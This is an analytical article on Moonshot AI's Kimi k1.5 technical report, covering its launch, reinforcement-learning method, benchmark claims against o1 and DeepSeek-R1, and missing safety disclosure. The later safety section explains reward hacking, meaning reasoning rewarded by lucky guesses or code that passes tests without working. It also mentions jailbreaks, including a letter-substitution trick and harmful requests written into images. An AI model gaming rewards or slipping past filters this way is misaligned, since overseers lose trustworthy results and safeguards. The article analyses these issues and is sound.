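# Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 technical report and what it says about safety

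## What is the Kimi k1.5 report, and how did it appear?

Kimi k1.5 is a large language model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched on 20 January 2025. It accepts images as well as text, and it works through a problem in writing before it answers. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the technical report released with the model, describes the training method in detail and reports scores level with those of OpenAI's o1, which began this line of work in 2024. The report has no section on safety.

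Newer models have long since superseded Kimi k1.5, most recently Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The report is still worth reading closely, partly because it was Moonshot's first technical report on how it trained a model, according to *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1* (Zheng, 2025). The company therefore had no earlier report of its own to follow when deciding what to include or leave out.

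### Reasoning models, and the documents that describe them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. Asked for 17 times 24, an ordinary chatbot may give a number straight away, while a reasoning model might first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then add the two to get 408. On a competition problem, the chain can run to many thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), with false starts and corrections. Moonshot built k1.5 in two versions, a long-CoT model that reasons at length and a short-CoT model trained to answer with far fewer tokens.

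Developers get a model to reason well largely through reinforcement learning, or RL. The model attempts a problem and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. k1.5's attempts scored basically 1 or 0. The training system ran the model's code against test cases for programming tasks, and compared its answer with the correct one for questions with a known answer. Nobody had to write out the ideal chain of thought for each problem. Du and colleagues present RL as a way around the limited supply of good text for ordinary training, because a model that explores problems and collects rewards produces new training material as it goes. OpenAI's o1 pioneered the approach, according to the article *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, and k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1, a rival model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, both followed it.

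Developers publish two kinds of document about such models, and readers easily confuse them. A technical report explains how the developer built a model and how the model scored. A system card covers the model's risks, including which safety tests the developer ran, what they found (such as how often the model gives in to a request for help with a crime), and which safeguards the developer put in place before release. Some companies combine the two, but a technical report does not have to cover safety, and the *Kimi k1.5* paper is a technical report. The company may have run safety tests internally that the paper leaves out.

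### From the Kimi chatbot to k1.5

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, friends from their student days at Tsinghua University, founded Moonshot in March 2023. That October they released Kimi, a chatbot whose selling point was that it could take in up to 200,000 Chinese characters in one conversation. According to The Decoder's *Chinese OpenAI o1 challenger Kimi k1.5 now available as free web version* (2025), Alibaba led a funding round of more than $1 billion in February 2024, and the company was valued at $3.3 billion that August, after Tencent and Gaorong Capital had invested. All three founders are among the 95 people who signed the k1.5 report alongside the collective name "Kimi Team".

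Moonshot began its "k" series of reasoning models in November 2024 with k0-math, a model for mathematics. In December it released k1, a "visual thinking" model that could also reason about pictures, and in January it released k1.5. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi hard against the full-blooded version o1 of multimodal* (2025) pointed out that the company had upgraded the series in three consecutive months. Moonshot pitched the new model as a "multimodal o1", meaning an o1 that handles images as well as text.

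Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China's o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced* (2025) describes Kimi k1.5 as one of several Chinese models released that month to compete with OpenAI's o1. The startup StepFun had shown an experimental reasoning model on 16 January, but compared it mainly with o1-mini and o1-preview rather than the full o1. Four days later, DeepSeek and Moonshot both claimed to have matched the full model.

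### The launch on 20 January 2025

DeepSeek introduced R1 on 20 January, and Moonshot launched k1.5 just over an hour later, according to Zheng. Pandaily also dates both launches to that day.

TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* (2025), however, dates the k1.5 launch to 19 January. Time zones could explain the discrepancy if Moonshot released k1.5 before 1 p.m. on the 20th in Beijing, when it was still the 19th in New York and California. Zheng gives the interval between the two launches but not the time of either. Wallstreetcn's article, reposted from another Chinese outlet, is time-stamped 00:16 on 21 January and says the release happened "just now". If that is roughly right, Moonshot released k1.5 late on the 20th in Beijing, when it was also the 20th in America, and time zones don't explain the discrepancy. "Just now" is a loose phrase, so the question remains open, but 20 January is the better-supported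 date.

Wallstreetcn called k1.5 the first model from any company other than OpenAI to reach the level of the full o1 in mathematics, coding and multimodal reasoning. But an hour before k1.5 launched, DeepSeek had claimed that R1 matched o1 in mathematics and coding, so k1.5 could be first only in multimodal reasoning, since R1 could not process images. The Decoder wrote that, according to Moonshot's own report, k1.5 matched or exceeded DeepSeek-R1 and other leading models. The results tables in the January text have no column for R1. They compare the long-CoT model with o1, o1-mini and the preview models QwQ-32B and QVQ-72B. A comparison with R1 would have been difficult because DeepSeek released it the same day.

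Moonshot put the 25-page report on the code-sharing site GitHub at launch and submitted it to the preprint server arXiv on 22 January. The January version of the abstract ended with a promise that k1.5 would soon be available on kimi.ai, Moonshot's chatbot service. By 25 January, The Decoder reported, anyone could use it there for free and without usage limits. Signing up required a Chinese or American phone number. The model now worked in English as well as Chinese, although Moonshot said it was still improving the English.

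### Closed weights, and what outsiders could test

Moonshot did not release the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, so anyone can download, run and examine that model. The day after the k1.5 launch, The Decoder noted that Moonshot had not made the k1.5 models publicly available. Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the project's GitHub page, has a summary, a link to the full report and a citation, but lists no software releases or packages.

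Even so, k1.5 gained some reputation for openness. Zheng cited both January launches as examples of Chinese companies "moving toward open-source models", treating Moonshot's technical report as equivalent to DeepSeek's weights. A detailed report may be almost as useful as the weights to a rival laboratory that wants to copy a training method, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to check how the model behaves.

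With R1's weights, a safety researcher could repeatedly run the same thousand harmful requests against the same fixed model, look at its internal activity, or retrain it slightly to see how easily its refusals could be removed. With k1.5, the researcher had only the chatbot. The version on kimi.ai could search more than 100 websites in real time and read up to 50 files at once, so a factual error might come from a web page rather than the model. A refusal might come from the model or from a filter Moonshot had placed around it. Moonshot could also change the model behind the service at any time, and outsiders could then no longer repeat an earlier test. Closed weights have one safety advantage, since a company can correct or withdraw a model it hosts but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. But they also leave the public more dependent on what the company chooses to disclose.

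An application programming interface, or API, would have been a middle option. It lets outside programmers send requests to a hosted model automatically and in bulk, which is how most independent testing of closed models works. The evidence that Moonshot offered one for k1.5 is patchy. TestingCatalog reported at launch that a preview of k1.5 was open for testing through Moonshot's developer platform. An online form titled *Application for the Kimi k1.5 model API*, now closed, suggests that developers had to apply, although the form does not show who owns it. Moonshot AI's *Platform Changelog* lists an image-reading model on 13 January 2025 and one called kimi-latest on 17 February, but has no entry for k1.5 from January to April. Moonshot probably gave some applicants a preview and never made k1.5 a regular API product.

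API customers did get a reasoning model from the same series a few months later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi 长思考模型 API 正式发布* ("Official release of the Kimi long-thinking model API") introduces kimi-thinking-preview as the newest member of the k series. The sample reply on the page is dated 29 April 2025. The API returned the chain of thought in a separate field from the answer, so outside testers could read the model's reasoning. Moonshot does not identify the model as k1.5, though, so testing it would not be a test of k1.5. Moonshot opened the international version of its platform, for developers outside China, on 20 May 2025, and the first model listed after that date in Moonshot AI's *New Feature Release Log* (2025) is Kimi K2, in July. The company also began publishing weights for its main line of models with K2.

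### Four versions of the report

Du and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 22 January 2025 and revised it on 5 March, 28 May and 3 June. The 3 June version is the current one, so most people who look the report up today read a text posted more than four months after the launch. If the authors had added or removed anything about safety in that time, it would change how one judges the original disclosure.

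The revisions seem to have been light. The files of the first three versions are all the same size, 614 kilobytes, and the fourth is slightly smaller at 603. The length that Wallstreetcn gave in January, 25 pages, is also the length on the arXiv record now. File sizes are weak evidence about wording, of course. A better check is *KIMI K1.5* (2025), a third-party Chinese translation dated January 2025, which still has the line about the service starting soon. Set beside the fourth version, it shows these differences:

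| Item | January text, in translation | Fourth version, 3 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of OpenAI's o1-mini on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition | 56.7 | 63.6 |
| Bar for QVQ-72B-Preview on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, in the opening chart | 63 | 71.4 |
| Last sentence of the abstract | k1.5 will soon be available on kimi.ai | Absent |

The first correction works slightly against Moonshot. It raises o1-mini's score, which narrows k1.5's lead on that test from about 21 points to about 14. The second appears to fix a slip. The January chart has three bars for MathVista, and the lowest must be QVQ-72B-Preview's, since the other two match k1.5 and o1. The results table in the same January text already gives QVQ 71.4, so the correction brought the chart into line with the table. The headline scores for k1.5 in the abstract are identical in both texts.

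The dates given for the LiveCodeBench results in the opening chart are no evidence that Moonshot tested k1.5 again for the current version of the paper, from June. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems sorted by date, and the chart labels the results as covering December 2024 to February 2025. The January translation has the same label and the same score of 62.5 for k1.5. The label is odd for a January text, because on 22 January the period had more than a month to go if it included February. Perhaps it describes a planned release of the benchmark rather than the problems that Moonshot actually used. The translator may also have worked from the March or May version, which may have kept the old abstract.

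None of the differences concerns safety. The revisions corrected a competitor's score and a bar in a chart. The translation includes no safety test among its methods or main results, and the fourth version has no safety section. By the time that version appeared, k1.5 had been open to the public for more than four months, long enough for Moonshot to have learned a good deal about how people used it and where it failed.

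## How was the model trained, and do its reasoning claims hold up?

Moonshot trained k1.5 in four stages, and Du and colleagues spend most of their report on the last, reinforcement learning. The first stage, pretraining, produced a base model that predicts the next token. Moonshot began with text alone (English, Chinese, code, mathematics and general knowledge), then added images until mixed image-and-text data made up 30% of the total. It then trained the model on higher-quality text and synthetic question-and-answer pairs, a phase called "cooldown". To finish pretraining, the team raised the maximum length of the training sequences from 4,096 tokens to 131,072 ("128k" in the report). Moonshot does not disclose how many parameters the model has.

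In the second stage, Moonshot fine-tuned the model on about two million example answers, half of them involving images. The third stage was a short warm-up on a small set of long chains of thought, which the team obtained through prompting and checked for accuracy. These chains show a model planning, checking its work and trying another approach. The warm-up prepared the model for the fourth stage, RL, which can only reinforce what a model already does now and then.

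### Deciding what counts as correct

The reward in RL is 1 or 0 and depends only on the final answer, so the chain of thought is not graded. Grading the answer takes some care, because a simple text comparison would mark (a + 2)(a − 2) wrong if the reference answer were written as a² − 4, even though the two are equal.

Moonshot trained two reward models to compare an attempted answer with the reference answer, each on about 800,000 examples. One returned only a number, while the other wrote out its reasoning before giving a judgment. In manual spot checks, the first was right 84.4% of the time and the second 98.5%, and Moonshot used the second to train Kimi k1.5. Moonshot does not say how many answers it checked, which makes the 98.5% hard to judge.

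DeepSeek was warier of learned graders. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on its rival model, says the company graded reasoning tasks with fixed rules because models can learn to exploit a neural grader during large-scale RL.

Many programming problems on the web come without test cases, so Moonshot used the base model to generate them. The team kept a test case if at least 7 of 10 known solutions produced matching results, and kept the problem if at least 9 of the 10 passed all the kept test cases. The training set included 323 of the 1,000 contest problems sampled.

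### One update, step by step

RL training runs in rounds. At the start of round $i$ the training program freezes a copy of the model, $\pi_{\theta_i}$, and then adjusts the live model, $\pi_\theta$, to maximise this quantity:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(y,z)\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y,y^*)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_i}(x)\big)\Big]$$

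Here $x$ is a problem from the training set $D$, $y^*$ its correct answer, $z$ the chain of thought, $y$ the model's answer and $r$ the reward. The first term in the brackets is the average reward, and the second penalizes the model for drifting away from the frozen copy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\tau$ sets the weight of the penalty.

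The problem has an exact solution. The ideal new model multiplies the old probability of each response by $\exp(r/\tau)$, then divides by a constant, $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With $\tau = 1$, a correct response would become about 2.7 times as likely relative to a wrong one. Computing $Z$ exactly would mean summing over every text the model could write, so Moonshot samples $k$ responses per problem and estimates $Z$ from those. Moonshot found that it could replace $\tau \log Z$ with the average of the $k$ rewards, $\bar r$, which is close to $\tau \log Z$ when $\tau$ is large. A later theoretical analysis, *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026), concludes that this shortcut adds a further restraint on training.

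The training program then moves the live model towards the ideal one along this gradient:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j,z_j|x)\,\big(r(x,y_j,y^*)-\bar r\big)-\frac{\tau}{2}\nabla_\theta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j,z_j|x)}{\pi_{\theta_i}(y_j,z_j|x)}\Big)^2\right)$$

Suppose the model answers a problem four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 0, for a mean of 0.25. The correct response gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, so the update makes that whole chain of thought more likely. Each wrong response gets a weight of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 and becomes less likely. The second part of the formula is zero at the start of a round, when the live and frozen models are identical, and pushes the live model back toward the frozen one more strongly as they diverge.

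If all four responses are right, or all four wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem, so the choice of problems matters a good deal. Moonshot started with easier problems and moved on to harder ones, and it sampled each problem in proportion to its failure rate. A problem the model solves 20% of the time comes up eight times as often as one it solves 90% of the time. Sampling by failure rate alone would favour problems the model never solves, which are useless under this formula, but starting with easier problems probably helps offset this.

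The negative weights also matter. Du and colleagues' method learned from fewer samples than ReST, which trains a model to imitate its best responses and never penalises the bad ones. DeepSeek trained R1 with a similar method, GRPO, which also subtracts the group's mean but then divides by the standard deviation. GRPO would give weights of about +1.7 and −0.6 in the example above.

### What Moonshot left out

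The Kimi k1.5 report presents this recipe's simplicity as one of its main merits. The recipe omits three components that other researchers had used to improve reasoning.

One component left out of training was a value function, a second network that estimates at each step how well the attempt is going. If a half-finished chain of reasoning has two possible next steps, one leading straight to the answer and the other containing an error, a value function would give the wrong step a lower score. But a model that makes the error, notices it and recovers gets useful practice in recovering, and a reward based only on the final answer preserves that practice. The Kimi k1.5 technical report calls this a hypothesis and includes no run with a value function to test it. Leaving the network out also reduced the computation needed for training.

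Kimi k1.5's training also leaves out Monte Carlo tree search. In tree-search methods generally, a program keeps a branching record of partial solutions, a critic scores them, and the program extends the most promising branch. Du and colleagues point out that the partial solutions and the critic's feedback can both be written as text, so the whole search can fit into one long sequence. A model with a long enough context could try a branch, judge it and go back within a single chain of thought, with the number of tokens serving as the search budget.

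The last component k1.5 omits is a process reward model, which grades every intermediate step. The Kimi k1.5 report gives no separate argument against these models, but its objection to value functions seems to apply, since a step-by-step grader would also penalize errors that the model later corrects. k1.5's scores show that a model can reason well without any of these components, but not that adding one wouldn't have helped.

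### Making room for long chains

A model that searches within its chain of thought needs room for a long chain. Moonshot let the chain grow to 128k tokens during reinforcement learning, but one very long attempt could then hold up a whole round while machines that had finished shorter attempts sat idle.

The team's solution was partial rollouts (a rollout is one attempt at a problem). Each attempt gets a fixed token budget per round. When it runs out, the system saves the unfinished text and continues from there in the next round. With a budget of 30,000 tokens, for example, a 100,000-token attempt would take four rounds, and the system would generate only the newest segment in each. Earlier segments come from slightly older versions of the model, and the team could exclude some of them from the training update. The system also cuts off attempts that start repeating themselves.

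As evidence that longer responses help, Du and colleagues present curves in which accuracy and response length rise together over about 150 rounds of training. On AIME 2024, the trend line rises roughly 3.4 percentage points for every 1,000 extra tokens. According to their caption, the training curves come from an internal model "with much smaller model size" than k1.5. That model was also getting better at mathematics as training went on, so the slope is not the effect of length alone. For k1.5 itself, the report says only that performance on hard benchmarks kept improving up to 128k tokens. In a separate experiment with two model sizes, the smaller model could reach comparable accuracy by writing longer chains of thought, but the larger one generally needed fewer tokens.

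### Getting the length back down

Long chains cost money, and the authors noticed "overthinking", with responses growing much longer as RL went on. They added a length reward that compares each response with the others to the same problem:

$$\lambda = 0.5-\frac{\mathrm{len}-\mathrm{len}_{\min}}{\mathrm{len}_{\max}-\mathrm{len}_{\min}}$$

A correct response receives λ. A wrong one receives λ or 0, whichever is lower, so the model never earns a bonus for being briefly wrong. For three responses of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, the length rewards would be:

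| Length in tokens | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The length reward depends on how a response compares with others in its group. A correct 3,000-token response would have earned 0.5 if it had been the shortest. Moonshot multiplied the length reward by a weight, which the report does not give, and added it to the main reward. Because the penalty could slow early learning, the team trained without it at first and then turned it on.

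The report describes four stronger measures for the short-CoT model, which it calls long2short. Model merging, the crudest, averages the weights of a long-CoT model and a short one, with no further training. In shortest rejection sampling, the team drew eight responses to each question and fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Here the better response was the shortest correct one, and the worse responses were either longer and wrong, or correct but 1.5 times as long. Long2short RL was a second round of reinforcement learning, with the length penalty on and a much lower cap on response length.

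Long2short RL gave the best accuracy for the number of tokens used. The resulting model scored 60.8 on AIME 2024, averaged over eight runs, with an average of 3,272 tokens per response. The long-CoT model scored 77.5, almost 17 points higher, so the shorter responses kept much but by no means all of the benefit of long reasoning.

### Did k1.5 match o1?

The scores below date from January 2025, when o1 was the leading model. On its *o1* page, the research group Epoch AI ranks o1 first of the 86 models it tracked when o1 was released, and 124th of 248 by June 2026.

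k1.5 and o1 share six benchmarks in the report's main results table. Besides AIME, LiveCodeBench and MathVista, they are MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), Codeforces (a programming-contest site, with scores given as a percentile of competitors) and MMMU (college-level questions with images). The table here adds a later o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Benchmark | k1.5 long-CoT | o1, in the k1.5 report | o1, December 2024 version | DeepSeek-R1 |
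|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (percentile) | 94 | 94 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.5 | 67.2 | 63.4 (other questions) | 65.9 (other questions) |
| MathVista | 74.9 | 71.0 | 71.0 | no image input |
| MMMU | 70.0 | 77.3 | 77.3 | no image input |

By Moonshot's own figures, k1.5 beats OpenAI's o1 on three tests, ties on one and trails on two. Its 3.1-point lead on AIME equals about one problem in 30, and its lead on MATH-500 about seven problems in 500. Its deficit on MMMU is larger, at 7.3 points, and QVQ-72B-Preview also scores slightly higher than k1.5 there, at 70.3. The abstract supports "matching OpenAI's o1" with AIME, MATH-500, Codeforces and MathVista, the four tests on which k1.5 leads or ties. The two on which it trails appear in the opening chart and the results table.

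The o1 column mixes scores from two versions of the model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), from September, gives o1 94.8 on MATH, 74.4 on AIME, 73.9 on MathVista and 78.2 on MMMU. For the version released on 17 December, OpenAI (2024) published 96.4, 79.2, 71.0 and 77.3 in the same order, which are higher for mathematics and slightly lower for images. The k1.5 report's figures match September for mathematics and December for images, so o1 gets the lower of its two scores on all four tests. Du and colleagues do not explain the choice, and it may just reflect which page someone consulted. But the December page lists all four scores and had been public for a month when k1.5 launched.

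Compared with the December o1 alone, k1.5 leads only on MathVista, but in mathematics it trails by just 0.2 points on MATH-500 and about half a problem on AIME. "Matching o1" was a fair description of k1.5's mathematics but generous for its performance on programming and image tasks.

The Codeforces tie with o1 is weaker than it looks because the published percentiles come from different set-ups. According to the report's appendix, Moonshot had k1.5 write several programs for each problem, chose among them by majority vote, and used test cases that k1.5 had also generated, so the result measures the selection procedure as well as the model. OpenAI's simulated contests in September allowed ten submissions per problem and put o1 in the 89th percentile.

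### The 550% claim and the short-CoT model

In the abstract, Moonshot reports that its short-CoT model beats GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by "up to +550%". That figure comes from a single comparison on AIME 2024, where the model scored 60.8 and GPT-4o scored 9.3. The model's score is 280% above Claude's 16.0 and 55% above the 39.2 of DeepSeek-V3, the strongest rival in the report's comparison table. On LiveCodeBench, the lead over GPT-4o is 42%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were ordinary chat models rather than reasoning models, so one would expect k1.5 to beat them by a wide margin on competition mathematics.

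Elsewhere the short-CoT model was roughly level with its competitors. It scored 87.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where three rivals scored above 88, and 68.0 on MMMU, where GPT-4o scored 69.1. According to the appendix, its leading score on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, came from an intermediate model. Moonshot promised to update the score with the final model's result, and the June version still contains that promise.

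### DeepSeek-R1 and outside tests

In the developers' own results, R1 scored slightly higher than k1.5 on AIME, MATH-500 and Codeforces, contrary to The Decoder's statement that k1.5 matched or exceeded R1. Their LiveCodeBench scores are not directly comparable, because DeepSeek used a different set of questions, from August 2024 to January 2025. Compared with o1 on the same questions, R1 scored 2.5 points higher and k1.5 scored 4.7 points lower.

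Both sets of figures come from the developers. There is little independent evidence on k1.5, and the best of it concerns images. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MME-CoT*, tested multimodal models on 1,130 questions. For the 837 that required reasoning, human annotators had marked the key steps of a solution. The researchers measured how many of those steps appeared in a model's chain of thought and how many of the model's own steps were accurate. k1.5 had the highest combined score, ahead of GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o was the judge, any favouritism towards its own answers would have worked against k1.5, which makes the result more convincing. The test also assesses whether the reasoning is sound, while Moonshot's benchmarks consider only the answer.

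The test does not settle the comparison with o1. It also cannot confirm the competition mathematics scores, because Jiang and colleagues left out questions that need specialised theorems. They also found that models that reflect on their own work, as k1.5 does, were inefficient, and that around 30% to 40% of reflection steps did not help.

Surveys can make results look better confirmed than they are. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) lists k1.5 at 70.0 on MMMU and 74.9 on MathVista, the same scores Moonshot reported. The scores behind the o1 claim still come from Moonshot's own testing.

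### What became of the method

Moonshot reused parts of k1.5's training method for a later model, K2. In the technical report *Kimi K2* (July 2025), its researchers adopt k1.5's policy optimisation algorithm "as the foundation for K2". The objective has the same form, with the average reward used in place of the term that is hard to compute. They also kept partial rollouts, followed most of k1.5's methods for preparing pretraining data, and used k1.5 to write candidate answers for K2's fine-tuning.

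For K2, Moonshot changed the training to give each type of task a token budget and penalise responses that overran it. The researchers also mixed in hand-picked examples so that the model would not forget what it had learned earlier, and they lowered the randomness of its sampling as training progressed. Without extended reasoning, K2 scored 69.6 on AIME 2024, against 60.8 for the short-CoT k1.5, and 97.4 on MATH-500, above even the long-CoT k1.5's 96.2. K2 also had a new architecture, new data and a new optimiser, so nobody can tell from those scores how much of the gain came from the RL algorithm.

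## What does the report say about safety and limitations?

The current version of the Kimi k1.5 report, from June 2025, has no section on safety, ethics or limitations. Du and colleagues report no tests of whether k1.5 refuses harmful requests or withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They also give no results on bias or on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon.

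Moonshot ran the model on 12 benchmarks, none of which measures safety. Four cover general knowledge and language (MMLU, IF-Eval and the Chinese tests C-Eval and CLUEWSC), five cover mathematics and programming (AIME 2024, MATH-500, Codeforces, LiveCodeBench and HumanEval-Mul), and three use images (MMMU, MathVista and MATH-Vision).

### The fine-tuning data

Safety work could still appear in the account of how Moonshot trained the model. Developers commonly teach a model to refuse during fine-tuning, by adding examples in which it turns down a dangerous request. Du and colleagues break down the text half of their fine-tuning data like this:

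| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| General question answering | 500,000 |
| Coding | 200,000 |
| Mathematics and science | 200,000 |
| Long-document tasks, such as summarising | 20,000 |
| Creative writing | 5,000 |
| Total listed | 925,000 |

The Kimi k1.5 technical report puts the whole text set at about 1 million examples, 75,000 more than its listed categories add up to. The difference may be due to rounding or unlisted categories. None of the listed text categories is labelled as safety, and neither are any of the image categories, which include reading charts and recognising text.

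The data may still have contained refusals. Moonshot could have filed thousands of them under general question answering, since a refusal is an answer to a question. Human annotators also ranked the model's draft answers in that category and improved the best ones, and they may well have ranked harmful drafts lower. The report does not include the annotators' instructions.

Reinforcement learning leaves less room for unreported safety training. k1.5 was rewarded for correct answers, with an adjustment for length, and a request for help with a burglary has no correct answer to check a response against. Based on the published account, if k1.5 learned to refuse at all, it probably did so during fine-tuning.

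### Reward hacking and the guessable-question filter

The passage closest to a recognised safety topic concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Safety researchers worry that a model could also do this in real work, for example by writing code that passes its tests but doesn't do the job. Du and colleagues have the narrower concern that some hard problems have easily guessed answers, so a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning and still receive the full reward. Training then reinforces the bad reasoning.

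As a precaution, Moonshot dropped multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from the reinforcement learning set. It also had a model guess the answers to the remaining question-answering problems without any chain of thought, and removed any problem the model got right within eight tries.

If each guess has a probability $p$ of being right and the guesses are independent, the filter catches a question with probability $1-(1-p)^8$:

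| Chance that one guess is right | Chance that the filter removes the question |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 2% | 15% |

The filter is therefore very good at catching questions with only a few plausible answers, such as how many real solutions an equation has. It quickly becomes unreliable as the chance of guessing correctly falls. A question that a guesser gets right one time in twelve has about an even chance of staying in the training set, and most questions guessed right one time in fifty stay in.

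The 90% figure assumes that the eight tries are independent, which is generous. If a question has four plausible answers and the model always gives the same one, eight tries are worth no more than one, and across many such questions the filter would catch about 25%. The filter also wrongly removes questions the model can answer from memory, but this does little harm because such questions would teach the model little about reasoning.

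The questions that slip through can still reinforce faulty reasoning. If the model attempts one eight times and succeeds only once, by a lucky guess, k1.5's training formula gives that attempt a weight of +0.875, which makes its faulty reasoning more likely to recur. Moonshot also sampled problems more often when the model kept failing them, so training would return to these questions often.

Du and colleagues found that eight tries removed most of the easily guessed questions, but they don't publish the number removed or estimate how many correct answers in training still rested on bad reasoning. They also don't examine whether the finished model games its tasks. In its September 2024 post introducing o1, OpenAI mentioned "interesting instances of reward hacking" from its pre-release safety tests and referred readers to the o1 system card for detailed results. Moonshot's filter is a sensible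 way to clean data and may have made k1.5's reasoning more honest, but it isn't evidence of how k1.5 behaves when someone asks it to do harm.

### Safety words with other meanings

A keyword search of the report would turn up several more promising phrases, most of which have little to do with safety in context.

Du and colleagues describe a secure "sandbox", an isolated environment in which the training system runs code the model has written. Isolation is a useful precaution because generated code can delete files or tie up a machine. It protects Moonshot's computers during training, but not someone who later runs k1.5's code on their own computer. Du and colleagues report figures for the sandbox's speed, including how quickly it can start a new container, but no test of whether code could escape from it.

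Moonshot addresses hallucination, the confident invention of facts, in the appendix on pretraining data. It limited the share of machine-written image captions because a captioning model with too little knowledge of the world can describe things that aren't there, and k1.5 might learn to do the same. This is the report's clearest measure against a known failure of language models, but it covers only one kind of training data, and the report includes no figure for how often k1.5 hallucinated afterwards.

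The report refers to "human values" only once, in the same appendix, where Du and colleagues consider the ability to read text in images essential for aligning the model with those values. In AI safety, alignment with human values usually means that a model's goals and behavior are acceptable to people. Here it seems to mean that people want a model that can read a photographed receipt or a scanned page. The appendix doesn't mention the risk that a user could get a harmful request past a filter that checks only typed text by writing the request in an image.

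"Problematic content" is the most misleading of these phrases. In the report it means duplicate pages, machine-translated text and low-quality material scraped from the web, rather than the abuse, personal data or instructions for making weapons that a reader might expect. Removing this material improves the model but doesn't obviously make it safer.

### The limits it does admit

Du and colleagues acknowledge some unsolved problems in different parts of the paper. They want to reduce k1.5's overthinking without discouraging exploration. They also name credit assignment as a subject for future research. When a chain of thought runs to thousands of tokens and receives a single reward at the end, it is hard to work out which steps contributed to that reward. Better models for verifying answers and the efficiency of reinforcement learning with very long contexts are also open problems.

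Two of these have some bearing on safety. If a training system can't determine which steps earned the reward, or whether a right answer came from sound reasoning, the model's chains of thought may be a poor guide to how it reached its answer. That would make it harder to supervise the model by reading its reasoning. The report treats both limitations as obstacles to better performance.

All four are problems for the people training the model. Someone deciding whether to rely on k1.5 would need to know other things, such as which languages it handles badly or how often it gets facts wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* is more useful to that reader. It includes R1's result on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, even though R1 scored lower than o1 (30.1 against 47.0).

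In the pretraining appendix, Du and colleagues also complain that many open models come with too little information about their data. They write that Moonshot will not release its own model for the time being, but will provide a "comprehensive disclosure" of its data pipeline and methods. They describe the data sources, quality filters and pretraining stages in some detail, but omit the number of parameters and the computing power used in training. They say little about the architecture beyond calling the model a variant of the Transformer, the standard design for language models, and leave their architecture experiments for later publications.

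Strictly speaking, the promise covers data and methods, so a missing parameter count doesn't break it. But "comprehensive" is a strong word even for the data, because Moonshot explains in the appendix how it judged whether a document was well written and informative but mentions no step for removing private information or dangerous instructions.

### Compared with o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are the natural comparisons for judging how unusual this was, since Moonshot claimed k1.5 matched o1 and launched it on the same day as R1. OpenAI had put its o1 system card on arXiv in December 2024, a month before k1.5 came out. Du and colleagues cite the card once, in a passage on training infrastructure, as an example of reinforcement learning applied to language models. They also cite OpenAI's September post, which has its own safety section.

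The o1 column in this table draws on that post, a second OpenAI publication about safety training, and a government evaluation, all published before k1.5.

| | Kimi k1.5 | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1, first paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | None described | Model learns written safety rules and reasons about them | A reward for harmlessness in the last training stage |
| Safety tests | None reported | Refusal and jailbreak tests by OpenAI; capability tests by two governments | None reported, apart from one side effect of safety training |
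| Stated limitations | Overthinking, credit assignment, verification, training efficiency | Early version less suited to some language tasks | Four weaknesses in capability, none in safety |
| Model size | Not given | Not given in these sources | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active at a time |

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains o1's safety training. The company first trained a model to be helpful, without using safety data. It then showed the model its written safety rules alongside test requests, collected responses whose chains of thought referred to the rules, and removed the rules from the prompts. Fine-tuning on those examples taught the model to recall the rules unaided. A final round of reinforcement learning used a reward model that was given the rules. In one example, a user disguises a request for untraceable payment methods with a simple letter-substitution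 code, and o1 decodes the request, recognises the trick and refuses.

Everything Du and colleagues describe could fit into the first of those steps. Either Moonshot did something like the later steps and left them out of the report, or it released a model that had been through only the first.

OpenAI's tests compared o1-preview, the early version of o1, with GPT-4o. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, o1-preview gave a safe response 93.4% of the time and GPT-4o 71.4%. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound alarming, o1-preview complied with 97.6% of the requests and GPT-4o with 92.4%. OpenAI was testing its own models, so these results call for the same caution as Moonshot's mathematics scores.

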